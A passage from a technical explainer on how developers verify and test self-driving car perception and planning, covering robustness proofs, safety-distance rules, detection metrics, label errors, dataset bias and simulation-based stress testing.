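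Networks for cars can be far larger than any in the contest. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion weights, is about 250 times as large as VGG-16 and more than 400,000 times as large as the transformers in the contest. Seven one-megapixel cameras would give a network 21 million brightness values at a time, while VGG-16 takes 150,528. A developer can verify a small component of such a system, but nothing in the contest results suggests that the whole system can be verified.

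Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In one contest set, a network trained for ε = 2/255 labelled 84% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For ε = 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. The photographs were 32 by 32 pixels and had only ten possible labels.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

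Even with unlimited computing power, proving local robustness would not prove that perception is safe. A man carrying a mattress across the road differs from every training image in thousands of pixels, and by far more than 1/255, so a proof about images close to one of another pedestrian does not cover him. Robustness also does not imply correctness. A network that fails to detect him may be provably robust, because it also fails in every nearly identical image. Engineers want to prove that the network detects every pedestrian, but nobody can specify that property in pixels.

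The same gap appears with ordinary physical changes. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems in a VNN-COMP set on camera movement, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Fog and adversarial patches alter an image much more, so developers mostly measure their effects rather than prove limits on them.

An image generator can extend a proof to physical changes in a scene, such as a change in the distance to the car ahead. In another contest set, a generator network draws a car ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four that vary the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the drawing. The tool treats the two networks as one and checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance as all five numbers vary over a small range. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and disproved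 it in 12. The proofs cover only images the generator can draw, which were at most 64 pixels wide. A generator is also unlikely to draw objects that were missing from its training images, such as a mattress.

### Formal rules for the planner

Planning is easier to specify than perception because its inputs are already distances and speeds. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action. A car that obeys them should never cause a crash. The minimum following distance is

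d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the longest distance the rear car can need to stop, and the last gives the shortest distance the front car can need. If the gap is at least the difference, the cars cannot collide.

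For two cars at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared,

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

The distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If a wet road limits the rear car to b = 3, it rises to 62 metres. A car that used cautious values throughout would leave gaps that other drivers constantly fill.

According to a survey by Manas and colleagues, Rizaldi and colleagues wrote a similar safe-distance rule in the proof assistant Isabelle and had the computer check it. The guarantee holds only under the stated assumptions. Rules can also conflict, for instance when a car must cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. The survey describes "rulebooks" that rank the rules so that a planner breaks the least important one first.

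None of this protects against bad inputs. If perception reports a gap of 44 metres when the true gap is 40, the planner finds that the car satisfies the rule. In the worst case allowed by the formula, the car then hits the one in front at about 5 metres per second, or 11 miles per hour. If perception misses the car in front, the planner has no gap to check.

### Contracts that limit the perception error

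Since perception is never perfect, a more useful question is how large its errors may be before the proof for the planner fails. If the reported gap never exceeds the true one by more than 10%, the planner can keep a reported gap of 47.5 metres and be sure of the necessary 43.2. A perception contract states such a tolerance for each situation the car may be in. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

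- Conformance: in every safe state x and every environment covered, the perception output lies in the permitted set M(x).
- Correctness: for any output in M(x), the controller's action keeps the car in a safe state.

Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the physics of the car, but they check conformance against data because it depends on the network. The contract replaces "detect the car ahead" with a numerical requirement, which is progress on the missing specification. However, the data used to check conformance still has gaps where unusual cases are concerned.

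A car on the road has no access to the true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. From each perception output, their system estimates the set of true states that could have produced it, then acts as if the most dangerous one were real. They trained a second network to do this reverse mapping, using about 5,000 examples collected in three hours of simulated driving.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows a car and keeps to its lane, with an RSS formula for emergency braking. They combined three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With neural networks detecting the lane and the car ahead, it completed only the nine in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the car in front or left its lane. The planning rules were the same in both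 runs, so the difference came from perception alone.

The correction made 33 of the 45 failed scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. This is a good engineering result, because most of the fog and rain in the tests was severe by design. According to a theorem in the paper, the correction should have made all 45 safe, provided that the estimated set always contained the true state. The set contained it in only 91.2% of cases on test data, and not always in the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe. The safety proof therefore depends on an assumption that did not always hold in the experiment.

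### Probabilities inside the proof

A contract guarantees nothing once an error exceeds its limit. Peper and colleagues instead allow errors of any size and estimate how often each occurs. They divide the car's possible states and perception errors into cells and count the errors in recorded runs. If a network missed a pedestrian at 20 metres in 3 of 1,000 runs, the true miss rate would lie between 0.06% and 0.9% with 95% confidence. Their model uses this whole range rather than the single figure of 0.3%.

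A program called a probabilistic model checker then searches these ranges for the combination of values that makes an unsafe run most likely. The result is a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. A third number, 1 − γ, is the probability that the model still holds in a new environment.

This guarantee is more realistic than a fixed limit, but the model it needs grows quickly with the number of variables. The simulated car that must rock itself up a hill has only two variables, position and speed, but its model has about 12,000 combinations of state and error. A cruise control with seven variables, each divided into 30 steps, would have about 22 billion states before counting errors.

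Rare situations are a weak point here too. Cells with few observations give a very low 1 − γ, so Peper and colleagues propose using the median over all cells instead of the lowest value. Up to half of the cells may then fit worse than the reported figure, and these probably include rare, dangerous situations. The wording of the safety property also matters. One of their examples requires the car to stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian in the road, so a car that never observes the pedestrian satisfies the property as worded.

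### Monitors that compare two channels

Contracts and error models rely on data collected before the drive. A runtime monitor checks for errors during the drive, usually by comparing two perception systems. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that receives one list of objects from a camera network and another from a lidar network. It calculates a safety zone from the car's speed and steering angle. Within that zone, it compares the class, distance, width and height of each object and raises an alarm if the lists differ by more than set thresholds.

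The researchers tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. It raised the alarm when only the lidar detected a wooden dummy inside the zone. It correctly raised no alarm when the dummy stood outside the zone, or when both sensors detected a traffic light. These tests show that the program works as designed, but they don't measure how often it misses errors or raises false alarms. Even a low rate of false alarms would matter in traffic, because at ten comparisons per second, one false alarm in 10,000 comparisons would mean one about every 17 minutes.

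The monitor also treats two empty lists as agreement, so if both networks miss the man with the mattress, it reports that perception is valid. In this prototype, the two channels used the same type of detector, which makes shared errors more likely.

Calculations for redundant systems often assume that such shared errors do not occur. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains with three camera units, each with two channels. They calculated a hazard rate below one in ten million hours at speeds up to 120 kilometres per hour, assuming that the channels fail independently. The design accepts a result only if all three units agree, and otherwise the train goes into a safe state. A car on a motorway often cannot reach a safe state immediately, since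 an abrupt stop can itself cause a crash. Its monitor therefore needs a safe response to each alarm, and Aslam and colleagues left designing that response to later work.

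## Testing perception on recorded sensor data

Developers can test a perception network without driving a car by running it on recorded sensor data and comparing its output with labels of the objects that were actually there. The test can include cases that proofs about nearly identical images would not cover, such as a man carrying a mattress, provided that someone has recorded and labelled one. Engineers can also compare two versions of a network on the same recordings.

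The test begins with recorded drives. nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, has 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Two frames per second, or 40,000 in all, have boxes around the road users. Drawing boxes by hand is slow, so developers also use large networks to propose labels. These networks have more computing time than the one in the car, and they can use later frames, in which a half-hidden pedestrian may have stepped into view.

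Engineers then split the drives into three parts. In nuScenes, about 28,000 frames are for training and 6,000 for validation, which here means choosing between versions of a network. The other 6,000 are a held-out test set, which developers should use only to measure how well the finished network performs.

### Overlap, precision and detection rate

A tester first has to decide whether a box from the network matches a labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the label for a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the network's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Pedestrian tests usually require at least 0.5, so this detection counts as correct. KITTI, an older driving dataset, requires 0.7 for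 cars, so a car box with the same overlap would count as both a miss and a false alarm.

nuScenes uses the distance between the two centres on the ground instead, and averages the results for several limits from half a metre upwards, as *GraphBEV++* (2026) describes. A small position error can leave a narrow object such as a pedestrian with no overlap at all.

Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and the detection rate is the share of real objects that it finds. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the network returns five boxes. Going down the list in order of confidence gives:

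| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Detection rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | no | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | no | 60% | 75% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the car has no false alarms but misses half the pedestrians. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds three of them and has one false alarm. Average precision combines all thresholds into one number, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. In this example, that is the precision at each correct detection, with a zero for the pedestrian the network never found, divided by the number of pedestrians:

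(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average precision averaged over all classes. If the same network scores 0.85 for cars and 0.56 for cyclists, its mAP is 0.70. The nuScenes detection score gives mAP half the weight and divides the other half among errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes.

A car on the road, however, uses one threshold, and the choice strongly affects how many pedestrians its detector misses. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the share of pedestrians missed from 1.2% to 10.8% for the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, and from 5.9% to 62% for a small version of YOLOv12.

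### What an average leaves out

Two detectors that each find 990 of 1,000 road users both have a detection rate of 99%, even if one misses ten parked cars more than 50 metres away and the other misses ten children just in front of the bumper. mAP has the same weakness within each class, because missing a distant car in another lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead.

The scores also treat each frame separately. Suppose a detector works at ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her for a full second would be

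0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion.

But whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame, such as a dark coat or a parked van, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after a miss there is a 90% chance of missing her again in the next frame. The detector can still miss 10% of frames overall, if it rarely loses a pedestrian it has already found. The chance of missing her for a full second is now

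0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.039, or one in 26.

A car at 30 miles per hour covers 13 metres in that second. The two detectors have the same detection rate, but one is much more dangerous.

Long runs of misses occur in real data. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a car directly ahead that a detector combining cameras and lidar failed to match for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. The detector missed 44% of the cars in the dataset, but if misses were independent, even that high rate would give a run of 160 a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷. Some of the 160 misses may be less alarming than they look, because a box more than 2 metres from the labelled centre also counted as a miss.

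*Failing to Learn* (2017) presents a method that finds likely errors in unlabelled recordings by looking for objects that vanish and reappear. It shows that errors can be concentrated at particular locations, so a whole fleet may make the same mistake there.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the drive

One remedy is to measure how much an error changes the car's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a score that requires running a planner twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. The planner assigns a probability to each place the car might go. If p is a probability from the first run and q the corresponding one from the second, the score is the sum over all places of

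p × ln(p/q).

Suppose the planner can only brake or drive on. With the pedestrian in the list, it gives braking a probability of 90% and driving on 10%. Without her, the probabilities are reversed. The score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car and the probabilities stay the same, the score is zero. People shown scenes on which this score and ordinary ones disagreed sided with the new score 79% of the time.

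The result depends on the planner, though. A missed pedestrian costs nothing if the planner would have stopped for a red light anyway, or if it handles pedestrians badly. Kaul and colleagues avoid running a planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with reaction time t needs a deceleration of

b = v²/(2(R − vt)).

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake gently, at 2.0 metres per second squared, to avoid hitting a stopped car 50 metres ahead. If the stopped car is 20 metres ahead, it must brake at 5.6 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. For a phantom object, the researchers instead add up the speed that the car would lose by braking for it.

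They applied these measures to three detection systems on nuScenes and a second dataset, Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. On nuScenes, the system with both cameras and lidar produced 454 critical phantom cars, against 4,816 for one of the lidar-only systems, but it also had more critical misses, 919 against 696. The comparison is not quite fair, because all three systems used the same confidence threshold, which can be strict for one network and lenient for another. The counts of critical misses are also too high because the method does not account for lanes, and about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path. This makes the counts a poor estimate of danger, though the method is still a good way to find cases for an engineer to examine.

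*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric that takes into account an object's speed, size and distance, and the damage a collision could do. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes an average precision that counts only visible objects that significantly affect the planned path. It compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres, because a car at a slight angle can have the right centre and still stick out into the lane.

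### How well the scores predict driving

Surprisingly, the ordinary scores predict driving fairly well. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car. With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic. They then calculated the correlation between each bench score and the driving results, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

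| Bench score | Correlation with overall driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Mean average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Giving nearby objects more weight in mAP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955. The planner-based measure did worse than plain mAP, which weakens the case for testing perception by its effect on the plan instead of by the objects it detects. But the study used only one planner, and half of the detectors were versions saved midway through training, which widened the range of quality. Each detector was also tested over only 54 kilometres of driving, so collisions must have been common. The correlations show that cars with much better detectors crash less in simulation, but they give little evidence about whether raising mAP from 0.80 to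 0.81 removes any of the rare failures that matter in a driverless fleet.

For planners, the choice of score matters more. The traditional score is the distance between the planner's proposed path and the path the human driver took in the recording. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results on recorded data with results from closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a simple network, given only the car's own speed and acceleration, could match the best planners on nuScenes by the traditional score. Most driving consists of carrying on as before, so a network can imitate it without information about the car's surroundings.

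A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, scores each proposed path over four seconds on collisions, leaving the road, near misses, comfort and progress. Across eight planners, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. But the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, and NAVSIM's progress component predicted it much better (0.83) than the collision component did (0.45), so the high correlation does not make NAVSIM a measure of safety. The planner with the best collision result came fifth in closed-loop driving because it was too cautious.

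### Errors in the labels

All these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct. In the example with four pedestrians, suppose the false alarm at 0.70 was a real pedestrian whom the labellers missed. The network then found four of five people, and its average precision was 0.80 instead of 0.69. Label errors that make the score too high are worse for safety. If the labellers and the network both missed a fifth pedestrian, the true detection rate was 60%, but the measured rate is 75%. Such shared misses are more likely when the labels come from a network trained on similar data.

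Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four public datasets to see how common missing labels are. Some workers marked every possible object, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. Most of the added objects were small, hidden or in areas that the original labellers had deliberately left out. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which at least 80% of the judges agreed, the missing objects came to 2.4% of the original number. Reviewers found that the new labels still lacked 11.6% of all visible objects. The detectors' scores changed with the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same. A developer can therefore use imperfect labels to choose the better of two networks, but not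 to establish that a network misses only one pedestrian in 10,000.

Software can find some of the errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that automatic detection missed up to 66% of the errors. *AutoVDC* (2025) describes using vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to review labels. The method found 39 genuine errors in KITTI test data, including vans labelled as cars and boxes drawn around completely hidden objects.

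Vision-language models can make many mistakes. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked three of them to list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from Boston, which two people had relabelled. The best model, GPT-4.5-preview, gave a completely correct list for 28.7% of the images, GPT-4o for 22.9% and the open model LLaVA for 7.8%. The test was strict, since a single wrong count made a list incorrect. However, GPT-4.5-preview also overlooked far more objects (1,591) than it invented (252), which is more worrying because a checker that tends to overlook objects is badly suited to finding pedestrians that another network has missed. Current models are far more capable than these, so a developer would have to repeat the test with the model it intends to use.

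### Leakage and gaps in coverage

A held-out test set is useful only if it differs from the training set. Data leakage occurs when information about the test set gets into training, for example when neighbouring frames of one video are split between the two sets. Using the test set repeatedly also leaks information, because developers keep the changes that happen to raise the score.

Keeping each drive entirely in one set does not prevent leakage if cars return to the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that about 80% of validation frames and 85% of test frames in nuScenes lie within 5 metres of a training frame. For Argoverse 2, the figures are 45% and 42%. The study tested networks that map lanes and kerbs from sensor data. Such a network can recognise a building and reproduce the map it learned there instead of detecting the lanes and kerbs. When the researchers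 separated the training and test areas, some networks lost more than 45 points of mAP on a scale of 100. Object detectors are probably affected less because the cars and pedestrians on a street change between visits, though the buildings behind them stay the same.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. The engineers knew about leakage but had no routine for handling it. Those who train networks saw it as a matter of splitting data correctly, while design and verification engineers thought more about whether the data represented real driving. They mostly discovered leakage through suspiciously good or odd results, not with dedicated tools.

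Even with a clean split, a test covers only the conditions in the recordings. nuScenes covers about 5 square kilometres and Argoverse 2 about 17. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled 8,311 street images from four test sets and found too few with fog or snow to analyse. Of the images they could classify by weather, 277 showed rain and 3,800 did not. The images contained 19,524 labelled adults but only 591 children, about 70 of them at night. By the 3/r rule, a detector that found all 70 could still miss 4% of children at night.

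### Night, bad weather, new cities and adversarial patterns

Testers measure the effect of a new condition by keeping the network fixed and changing the data. Li and colleagues ran eight ready-made pedestrian detectors on day and night images. They included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, who should have been fairly easy to detect.

| Share of pedestrians missed | Adults, day | Adults, night | Children, day | Children, night |
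|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 6.8% | 25.6% | 33.8% |
| PRNet | 34.8% | 72.6% | 56.9% | 93.0% |

The average miss rate for adults was twice as high at night as in daylight, but the differences between detectors were larger. The day and night images came from different drives, so street layout and crowding may account for part of the increase. The night images included few children, so the miss rates for them are imprecise. Cascade R-CNN's true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 45%.

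The same study suggests that detectors may perform worse in places unlike those they were trained on. The four detectors specialised for pedestrians missed between 43% and 65% of the people in a set of American street images, while the four general-purpose detectors missed between 3% and 8%. A likely reason is that developers commonly train specialised detectors on European street scenes. A proper test would compare the same networks trained with and without data from the new city.

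Fog is rare in recordings, so researchers often add it artificially. Datasets such as nuScenes-C consist of ordinary recordings with added disturbances, and the original labels remain valid. The tester can then compare how well a network detects the same pedestrian with and without fog, so differences between drives don't affect the result. However, artificial fog may not affect a camera or lidar as real fog does. The simulated fog and rain in which the networks of Miao and colleagues failed may have the same weakness.

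In a test with adversarial patterns, a program repeatedly adjusts a pattern, such as the design of a roadside billboard, to make the network's error as large as possible. Li and colleagues cite DeepBillboard, a system that does this to cause steering errors. The result shows what an attacker could achieve, but not how often a network fails in ordinary traffic. Harmless objects can have similar effects. Abrecht and colleagues mention a network that identified a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar into the picture. They also warn that training against adversarial patterns can make a network worse on ordinary images.

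### Which pedestrians detectors miss

An overall detection rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Children fared significantly worse in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. A 2019 audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found clearly worse results for children. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant average gap between women and men (1.2 percentage points) or between people with lighter and darker skin (0.4 points), but at night six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men.

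Size probably explains much of the gap for children, because small bounding boxes contain fewer pixels. The gap is just as dangerous with this explanation, since children are small on real roads too.

Occlusion and viewing angle also affect how often detectors miss pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher for pedestrians with a hidden hip, knee or ankle than for those with these joints visible. The difference was 12.2 points for a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points when part of the face or an ear was hidden. The miss rate was also higher for people seen from the side, as those crossing the road usually are, than for people seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or from behind (by 6.3 points). These effects kept the same direction when the researchers left out small, distant pedestrians.

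The scoring may explain part of the effect of hidden legs. If the label covers the whole body and the network draws a tight box around the visible upper half, the IoU is at most 0.5, and the test may record a miss even though the car would have braked. The effect was indeed strongest for general-purpose YOLO detectors, at about 33 points for a hidden knee, and weakest for Cascade R-CNN, at under 7. These tests also used single camera images, whereas a driverless car can combine many frames with lidar and radar. Even so, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle appears from the side with her legs hidden, and the detectors did worse in both conditions.

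## Testing the whole system in simulation

A simulator can show whether a perception error would cause a crash, because the software's decisions move a virtual car and change what happens next. On recorded data, a detector that loses a pedestrian for half a second only gets a slightly lower score, whether or not the car would have hit her. Developers can also repeat a dangerous scene in simulation thousands of times without endangering anyone. In principle, they could even simulate the hundreds of millions of miles needed to demonstrate safety statistically, as long as the virtual crash rate is a good guide to the real one.

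### Replay, reacting traffic and simulated sensors

The simplest kind of simulation, log replay, runs the driving software on sensor data from a real drive. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian before the car does, and engineers want to know whether the software would have stopped in time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo tests this. The simulation starts when the driver took over, with the car's true position, speed and acceleration at that moment. The software then drives the simulated car using the recorded sensor data, and a program checks whether the car overlaps the recorded position of another road user.

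Log replay tests perception on real images, but only while the simulated car stays close to the real car's path. Once the simulated car leaves that path, the images show the street from the wrong position. The other road users also can't react to it, so if it brakes earlier than the real car did, the recorded vehicle behind may drive through it. Where necessary, Waymo therefore uses a model of human behavior to estimate what the other driver would have done.

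In closed-loop simulation with reacting traffic, such models control the other road users from the start. Many of these simulators are fast because they give the planner a list of objects instead of generating images. They test prediction and planning, but a pedestrian appears in the list as soon as she is in view and is never missing from it unless engineers add artificial errors.

Sensor simulation calculates what the cameras, lidar and radar would record in the virtual scene. The complete software can then run, from processing those raw signals to braking.

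| Kind of simulation | Perception | Prediction and planning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Tested on real data | Tested for a few seconds | The recording stops fitting once the car leaves its original path |
| Reacting traffic with an object list | Not tested | Tested | Results depend on the models of other road users |
| Reacting traffic with simulated sensors | Tested on artificial data | Tested | Results also depend on how realistic the sensor data are |

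*Validation Approaches*, a teaching page on roboticlab.eu, recommends using a fast simulator to try many combinations of speed, gap and occlusion, then repeating the riskiest ones with full sensor simulation and a few on a test track. This saves a lot of computing, but it selects cases that are hard for the planner. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an empty road is easy for a planner that receives her exact position. The procedure might therefore never repeat that case with sensor simulation, where perception could miss her.

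### World models

One way to simulate sensors is to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a recorded drive and calculate new views of it. The reconstruction fails when the simulated car takes a very different route, because no camera recorded the surfaces that would then be visible. A world model is a neural network that generates the next sensor readings from the scene so far and the car's actions, so it can fill in the missing parts.

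In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model for simulating driving, based on Google DeepMind's general world model, Genie 3. DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and traffic, or change the weather by describing it in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, and a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Long scenes are harder because they need more computation and their image quality is difficult to maintain, so Waymo built a more efficient version for them.

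Generating scenes is an advance in testing rare situations, since developers no longer have to record a situation first. But Waymo's announcement doesn't include measurements of whether perception responds to generated scenes as it does to real ones. Gaps are usually visible in a reconstruction, but a world model fills them with plausible details that may be wrong. Engineers also have very little real lidar data to check a generated elephant against. A failure in a generated scene gives them something to investigate, but a pass is weaker evidence, and neither result shows how often the situation occurs on the road.

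### Searching for the likeliest crash

Running ordinary simulated traffic until something goes wrong is slow for the same reason as real driving. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents the method with an aircraft collision-avoidance system as the example, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies it to a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. A search program controls the surroundings, such as the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors, and looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a crash. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

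maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being in E,

where s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is what the search program does to it, and E is the set of crashes.

Suppose the car hits a pedestrian who sprints at a speed seen in one crossing in a million. Suppose it also hits one who walks a little fast (one in 20) if the sensors misplace her slightly (one in 50) and the tracker loses her for three frames (one in 100). If these three events are independent, they coincide in one crossing in 100,000, which makes this crash ten times as likely as the one with the sprinter. An engineer might easily overlook it because no single part of it is extreme. The search program finds such combinations by reinforcement learning, trying many sequences and repeating what earned a high score. It needs no access to the driving software's internals.

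In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the score that guides the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures. The method still doesn't measure how dangerous a car is, because if a car has 100,000 different ways to crash, the most likely one may account for very little of the total risk.

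### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does estimate the total. The tester makes dangerous events far more common than they are in real traffic, then gives each crash less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x in real traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, and c(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. Summing over all situations,

crash rate = Σ c(x) p(x) = Σ c(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x).

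The two sums are equal because q(x) cancels. The second one, however, is an average over situations drawn from the test, so n tests give the estimate

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × (c₁p₁/q₁ + c₂p₂/q₂ + … + cₙpₙ/qₙ).

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* uses this formula for driverless cars.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one test drive out of 100,000, and the car under test crashes in 20% of those drives and no others. A million ordinary drives would then produce only about two crashes. If the tester instead makes the other car cut in on half of all drives, each crash is weighted by the cut-in's original probability divided by its new one, or 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. A thousand drives then produce about 100 crashes, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000, which is also 2 per million.

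Choosing q is difficult. Suppose the same car also fails to detect a stopped lorry, in otherwise ordinary traffic, once in a million drives, which raises its true crash rate to 3 per million. Only 500 of the thousand accelerated drives are ordinary ones, so there is a 99.95% chance that the lorry crash never occurs and the estimate stays at 2 per million. If it does occur, its weight of 2 pushes the estimate to hundreds of times the true rate. The method is unbiased, so these errors cancel over very many repetitions, but a tester normally runs only one.

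### Accelerated testing since 2023

Real traffic has far too many possible situations for anyone to choose q by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a hostile move and which move to make. Such training had failed before because almost all moments of driving are harmless, and the network learns nothing about crashes from them. The researchers discarded the harmless moments, which made up 99.3% of the steps in one experiment, and trained on the rest. Their basic test was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane motorway.

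| | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Drives simulated | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Unweighted crash rate | 1.58 per 10 million drives | 3.21 per 1,000 drives |
| Crashes, approximately | 37 | 10,100 |
| Drives needed for a margin of 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

The ratio of the two crash rates gives an average weight of about 1/20,000 for a crash in adversarial traffic. After weighting, the total rate and the mix of crash types agreed with the results from natural traffic, although 37 natural crashes are too few to reveal a difference much smaller than a third. The accelerated test needed about 2,100 times fewer drives. It needed more crashes, about 290 instead of 30, because their weights varied and a few large weights could dominate the sum. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

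They also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. Those vehicles did not appear in the car's camera images, so the experiment tested planning and control more than perception. Later work has kept this emphasis. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a driving test in which one selected vehicle behaves dangerously and the rest behave naturally. The test selects dangerous moves by multiplying how often human drivers make them by the estimated chance that they would cause a crash. That estimate comes from a model of human driving, because nobody yet knows how the car under test will respond. The test therefore concentrates on situations that are dangerous for human drivers and gives no special weight to faults peculiar to neural networks, like the missed lorry.

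Other researchers have worked on p, the description of real traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* presents simulated traffic that reproduces real crash rates, types and severities, and warns that people may drive differently around an automated car. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select a representative set of test cases from a very large study of everyday driving while still covering high-risk cases. Any error in p passes directly into the result. If real drivers cut in three times as often as simulated ones, the estimated number of cut-in crashes will be a third of the true number, and running more simulated drives will not correct it.

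### Reconstructed fatal crashes

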